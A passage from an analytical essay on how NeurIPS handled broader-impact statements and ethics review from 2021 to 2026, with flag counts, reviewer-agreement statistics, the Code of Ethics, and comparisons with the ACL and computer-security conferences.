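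The reviewers sometimes had to ask for the discussion that had become optional. One complained that the authors had "largely ignored the possible negative societal implications of their work". In a retrospective on that year's reviews, NeurIPS (2021) reported that the checklist's pointers "were not enough" for ethics reviewers, who found it hard to judge whether authors had considered harm without reading the whole paper. The chairs acknowledged that designated sections on impact and limitations make this easier. As Ashurst and colleagues had warned, outsiders have the same difficulty, because a program can no longer extract a section with a known heading.

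On this evidence, the change made statements rarer and harder to find, and did little to make them deeper. It spared theorists a chore and readers some empty paragraphs, which partly addresses Grosse's fear that a compulsory statement would trivialise the subject. The statements may also have improved somewhat, but nobody has compared the two years using the same method. Authors had about as little reason as before to look hard for harm in their own work, and they now had to give up space to write about it.

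Hullman also blames weak incentives, and would have authors discuss harm in the related-work section, citing existing critical research. Authors already know how to write that section, and they expect reviewers to object if it omits something important. A commenter on the post replied that authors would cite any critical paper they could find at the deadline, good or bad, while empty statements only waste time. Meanwhile the International Conference on Machine Learning, another leading conference in the field, had introduced its own compulsory impact section. It gave authors with little to add a ready-made text about the many potential consequences of their work, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

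## Ethics review from 2021 to 2026

The conference expanded its ethics review while reducing the impact statement to a question on a checklist. The review covered only thirteen papers in 2020. In 2021 the conference recruited 105 ethics reviewers and assigned them every flagged paper, including those with no chance of acceptance. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) wrote in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that they wanted the reviews to be "educational, not prohibitive". A review with that aim can also help an author whose paper is likely to be rejected.

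### A flagged paper in 2021

Suppose a team submitted a paper on face recognition that used Celeb-1M, a dataset its creators had withdrawn. A technical reviewer could flag the paper on the review form and choose one or more areas of concern, such as privacy or legal compliance. An algorithm designed to balance workloads then matched the paper with two ethics reviewers who knew those areas. The team could see the flag when it wrote its first response to the technical reviews, but the ethics reviews arrived later, during the discussion period. The authors, the technical reviewers and the area chair could all reply to them.

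Most cases ended there, often with a request to discuss the problem in the paper. Sometimes the ethics reviewers also asked for changes such as extra experiments, a different dataset or limits on who could obtain the code. Only the serious cases went to the ethics review chairs and program chairs for a decision.

The ethics reviewers' expertise didn't closely match the concerns flagged in papers. Of the 105 ethics reviewers, 92 knew about bias and discrimination, but technical reviewers flagged only 34 papers for that. Thirteen knew about legal compliance, which came up in 28 papers. The most common concerns were harmful applications (52 papers) and privacy and security (51).

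Technical reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. NeurIPS accepted eight papers on the condition that their authors deal with an ethical problem, and all eight got in. It rejected one other paper on ethical grounds because the chairs thought the authors couldn't make the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions.

The organisers at first left the new track for datasets and benchmarks out of the ethics review, even though many of the problems concern data. They added it partway through. Reviewers flagged ten papers in that track, and the conference rejected one partly on ethical grounds.

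The chairs rejected four of thirteen flagged papers on ethical grounds in 2020 and one of 265 in the main track in 2021. These rates exaggerate any increase in leniency, because the thirteen had strong technical reviews and an area chair had shared the concern about each, while the 265 included many weak papers and mistaken flags. A fairer comparison counts only the flagged papers that were good enough to accept. NeurIPS accepted 16% of the flagged papers in 2021, or about 42, so it rejected roughly one in 43 of those that might otherwise have been accepted. That is still well below four in thirteen, but the numbers are tiny, and the area chairs' screening in 2020 had presumably removed the milder cases.

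The acceptance rate was 16% for flagged papers and 25.6% overall. Only one paper was rejected on ethical grounds, so ethical rejections explain almost none of this gap. Some reviewers flagged papers they disliked for other reasons, such as badly presented results, and authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers compared with 20% of all submissions. A flag may also have made technical reviewers less generous, but the figures can't show whether it did.

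### How often reviewers agreed

Each paper had several technical reviewers, but only eight papers at the conference received flags from more than one of them.

NeurIPS also tested the consistency of its decisions that year by having two independent committees review the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If the committees had picked papers at random, the expected overlap would have been about 0.6 (23 × 22 ÷ 882). The chance of three or more would have been about 2%, so the flags were not entirely random. But when one committee flagged a paper, the other did so only about 13% of the time, which means that whether a paper went to ethics review depended mostly on who read it.

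The ethics reviewers agreed more often. Two of them reviewed each of 202 papers. Both found an ethical issue in about 39% of the papers, neither did in about 35%, and they split on the other 26%. Reviewers found issues roughly half the time, so if they had guessed at that rate, they would have split on about half the papers. This is fairly good agreement for a subject on which people are expected to disagree. Another 48 papers had only one ethics review and so depended on one person's opinion.

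Reviewers disagreed more often about whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the issue, splitting on about 35% of the papers. These answers are hard to interpret. In 82% of the papers, at least one ethics reviewer indicated that the authors had not acknowledged the issue, yet in 35% both reviewers had said there was no issue, so at least 17% of the papers must be in both groups. Some reviewers apparently marked authors down for not acknowledging a problem that the reviewers themselves didn't see, or ticked the box because there was nothing to acknowledge.

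### Papers that nobody flagged

Late in the 2021 process, the program chairs searched the submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for work on surveillance or generating faces and voices. They found papers that reviewers should have flagged. Such a search would presumably have found the 2019 paper on reconstructing faces from voices.

Bengio and colleagues couldn't say how many other papers they had missed. The experiment with two committees allows a very rough estimate. If every flag had been justified, and the committees had been equally likely to notice any problem, each would have flagged only about one in seven or eight of the papers it should have. That estimate is probably too low, because so many flags were mistaken.

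A search treats every paper alike, which the reviewers plainly did not. But it finds only the kinds of problems the chairs already know about, so catching a new kind of risk still takes an alert reader. Hecht and colleagues' 2018 suggestion that authors address harms already in the news has a similar limit. The chairs recommended better guidance for reviewers and earlier, more systematic searches.

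### The 2022 and 2023 figures

The 2022 chairs searched for keywords again. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reported 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets track. The chairs invited 328 people to be ethics reviewers, and 128 agreed.

In 115 of the main-track cases, the technical reviewer had not chosen any area of concern, so someone had to check the papers by hand to work out what the concern might have been. They found no apparent problem in 103. The 2020 form had required reviewers to explain a flag in a few words, and dropping this requirement was evidently a mistake.

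The datasets track received fewer submissions, but a larger share of them raised ethical concerns. Of the 81 flagged papers, 50 had no apparent problem and 31 had confirmed ethical issues, 25 of them serious. Another four were severe enough that the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance but left the decision to the track's chairs. Luccioni and colleagues did not report the outcome of those four cases or the number of ethical rejections in the main track.

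They also reported some confusion about what the review was for. Some participants asked whether an ethical problem alone could get a technically sound paper rejected, although the 2020 call for papers had said it could. Others asked whether they needed approval from an institutional review board. The chairs did not require it, because access to such boards varies widely between countries.

In 2023, reviewers flagged 395 main-track papers and 107 in the datasets track, according to NeurIPS (2023). The ethics chairs that year gave the 2022 figures as 362 and 112, instead of 419 and 81. They labelled their statistics preliminary and did not explain the difference. Moving papers between tracks cannot fully explain it, because the totals also differ (474 and 500).

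The discrepancy affects one of the 2023 chairs' conclusions. They were "heartened" that fewer papers in the datasets track had been flagged than the year before. The number fell if the 2022 figure was 112, but rose if it was 81. The share of papers flagged fell in either case, from 25% or 18% to 11%, because submissions to the track had more than doubled.

The chairs' percentages for each area of concern are also slightly off, because they are shares of the 362 papers flagged in 2022 rather than the 395 flagged in 2023. For example, the chairs reported that reviewers had flagged 122 main-track papers for bias and discrimination, or 33.7%, but the correct share is 30.9%.

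The chairs noted that the share of flagged papers with concerns about bias had nearly tripled from 13% in 2022. Part of the rise comes from the review form. Reviewers had to name at least one area of concern in 2023, whereas in 2022 they had left that field blank for 80 papers. Excluding those papers, the 2022 share is about 17%, so the share slightly less than doubled.

The overall rate of flags fell in 2023, and the chairs believed this was because researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The fall could equally have happened because reviewers were paying less attention or had learned to stop flagging papers for bad presentation. In 2024 the rate rose to its highest level yet, which by the chairs' reasoning would mean that researchers were taking ethics less seriously.

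### Growth from 2024 onwards

Reviewers flagged 958 papers in 2024, nearly twice as many as the year before, according to a fact sheet from NeurIPS (2024). The number of ethics reviewers fell slightly.

| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Share flagged | Ethics reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (main track) | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 105 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 or 500 | 4.4% or 4.6% | 128 |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | 396 |
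| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | 377 |
| 2025 (main track) | 21,575 | Not given | Not given | 641 |

If each flagged paper in 2024 still needed two ethics reviewers, each reviewer had about five papers, the most that NeurIPS asked anyone to take. The fact sheet doesn't give the number of papers rejected or conditionally accepted on ethical grounds. For 2025, NeurIPS (2025) listed 641 ethics reviewers but not the number of papers flagged. No figures for 2026 seem to be public yet, but the conference may release some when it meets in Sydney in December.

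Ethics review still relies on technical reviewers to notice problems, and the growth in submissions affects it mainly through them. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes the difficulty of finding enough qualified people for 21,575 main-track papers, up from 9,467 submissions in 2020. The conference had more than 20,000 reviewers and had to take on more first-time area chairs. Even experienced reviewers struggled with some of the newer topics. A reviewer who can barely judge a method is unlikely to be good at spotting how someone could misuse it.

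*Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025* (Koniusz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) warned that late and poor reviews threatened the conference's long-term sustainability. The initiative introduced penalties for reviewers who neglected their duties, and the chairs rejected eleven papers that year because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. That is more than NeurIPS has reported rejecting on ethical grounds in any year.

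Ethics reviewers also have little time. In 2026 the main ethics review period ran from 6 to 20 July, and the International Conference on Machine Learning took place during the first week. Reviewers often need to read the whole paper, so five papers in two weeks is a lot for a volunteer with another job.

### The Code of Ethics

NeurIPS published a provisional Code of Ethics in 2022 and adopted it in April 2023, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024). The blogger at Computational Complexity had complained that outsiders couldn't tell why the conference rejected four papers in 2020. With the Code, authors can at least know in advance what reviewers will look for.

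Some of its rules are definite. In the version in the current handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), researchers must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage and should not use withdrawn datasets except to audit or criticise them. The conference does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. These rules are fairly easy to apply because a reviewer can check a wage or the name of a dataset.

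Most of the provisions on harm to society are looser. Under them, researchers should consider, for example, whether others could use their technology to discriminate against people or whether it will damage the environment. An author who concludes that the answer is yes can still submit the paper. This may be unavoidable, since almost any general method could help someone discriminate, and a strict rule would exclude many of the conference's papers.

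The Code now has an entry on surveillance, which fitted neither of the two grounds for concern that NeurIPS named in 2020. It opposes using surveillance to predict characteristics such as race or sexuality, or to endanger anyone's well-being. It also advises researchers to consult local laws before collecting surveillance data in bulk, though this offers little protection where the government conducting the surveillance also writes the laws.

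The Code partly addresses Domingos's fear of ideological reviewing, because an author can now argue that a paper meets a written standard. The 2024 guidelines also help by instructing ethics reviewers to treat a flag as a claim to confirm or disprove, and to remember that some concerns depend on culture and may not apply worldwide. But reviewers still have to decide what counts as a negative impact on people, and political disagreements are likely to affect that decision.

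### The rules in 2026

As in 2021, authors must complete the paper checklist but don't have to write a broader-impacts section, and any discussion of harm in the main paper counts toward the nine-page limit. The handbook lets authors put the discussion in supplementary material where appropriate, but reviewers don't have to read that material.

Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper. They send comments to the technical reviewers and the area chair, who consider them, and the authors can respond. In extreme cases the program chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", a phrase from the 2020 call. According to Littman's 2020 account, acceptance depended on the ethics reviewers, but the program chairs made the final decision then too, so little has changed in practice.

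In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the main reviews as the "sole decision-making process" and says that ethics review is not punitive. Researchers whose papers were rejected for gross violations received detailed guidance and an invitation to resubmit. But under the Code that ethics reviewers apply, NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication, inform the authors' institutions and impose sanctions at future conferences. A researcher whose paper gets a bad ethics review might reasonably worry about these penalties.

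Ethics reviews have also become less public. The conference publishes the ordinary reviews of every accepted paper, but since at least 2024 it has let authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews. This protects authors from a public accusation that may be based on a mistaken flag. But outsiders can no longer read the ethics reviews of every accepted paper, as Liu and colleagues did for 2021, and authors are presumably least likely to publish the embarrassing ones.

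### How other conferences do it

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, screens flagged papers before ethics review to catch mistaken flags. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) counted 391 flagged papers. Ethics chairs looked at all but about 20, which had already been withdrawn or rejected, and sent 75 for a full ethics review. Of the 56 papers with a listed outcome, reviewers found no issues in one, minor issues in 24 and major issues in 27, and recommended rejecting four. By comparison, at NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers found nothing wrong with about 35% of the papers they read.

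Screening saves the ethics reviewers much wasted effort, but it puts a heavy load on a few chairs, who may dismiss some real problems. ACL's reviewers make similar mistakes. The association's shared reviewing service asks them, in its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, to stop flagging papers merely because they lack an ethics section, which is optional there.

Computer-security conferences have moved closer to what NeurIPS did in 2020. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a 2026 study of the four leading security conferences, draws on their calls for papers, their review forms and interviews with 20 researchers. Three of the four have ethics committees. As at NeurIPS, these committees advise and the program chairs decide. Several interviewees attributed the formal procedures to the conferences' growth. When a program committee could meet in one room, its members could raise ethical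 concerns as they discussed each submission.

Another cause was a 2021 scandal over researchers who had deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux operating system without its maintainers' consent. One of the four conferences had accepted their paper.

In 2025, four years after NeurIPS dropped its compulsory section, USENIX Security introduced one and enforced it much more strictly than NeurIPS had. More than 20% of submissions failed in the first cycle, mainly because they had no ethics section. Many authors had not expected the requirement. Strict enforcement gets authors to include a section but doesn't guarantee a thoughtful one, and several interviewees warned that too much regulation would produce mere compliance. Some researchers might have a language model write the section, which was not a convenient option for NeurIPS authors in 2020.

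Reviewing finished papers also doesn't solve the timing problem that Prunkl and colleagues had raised. Luccioni and colleagues reported in 2022 that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had made ethics review part of project approval, and had cited NeurIPS as a reason. A review at that stage can change the choice of data or stop a project, whereas a conference can usually only ask for more discussion in the paper.
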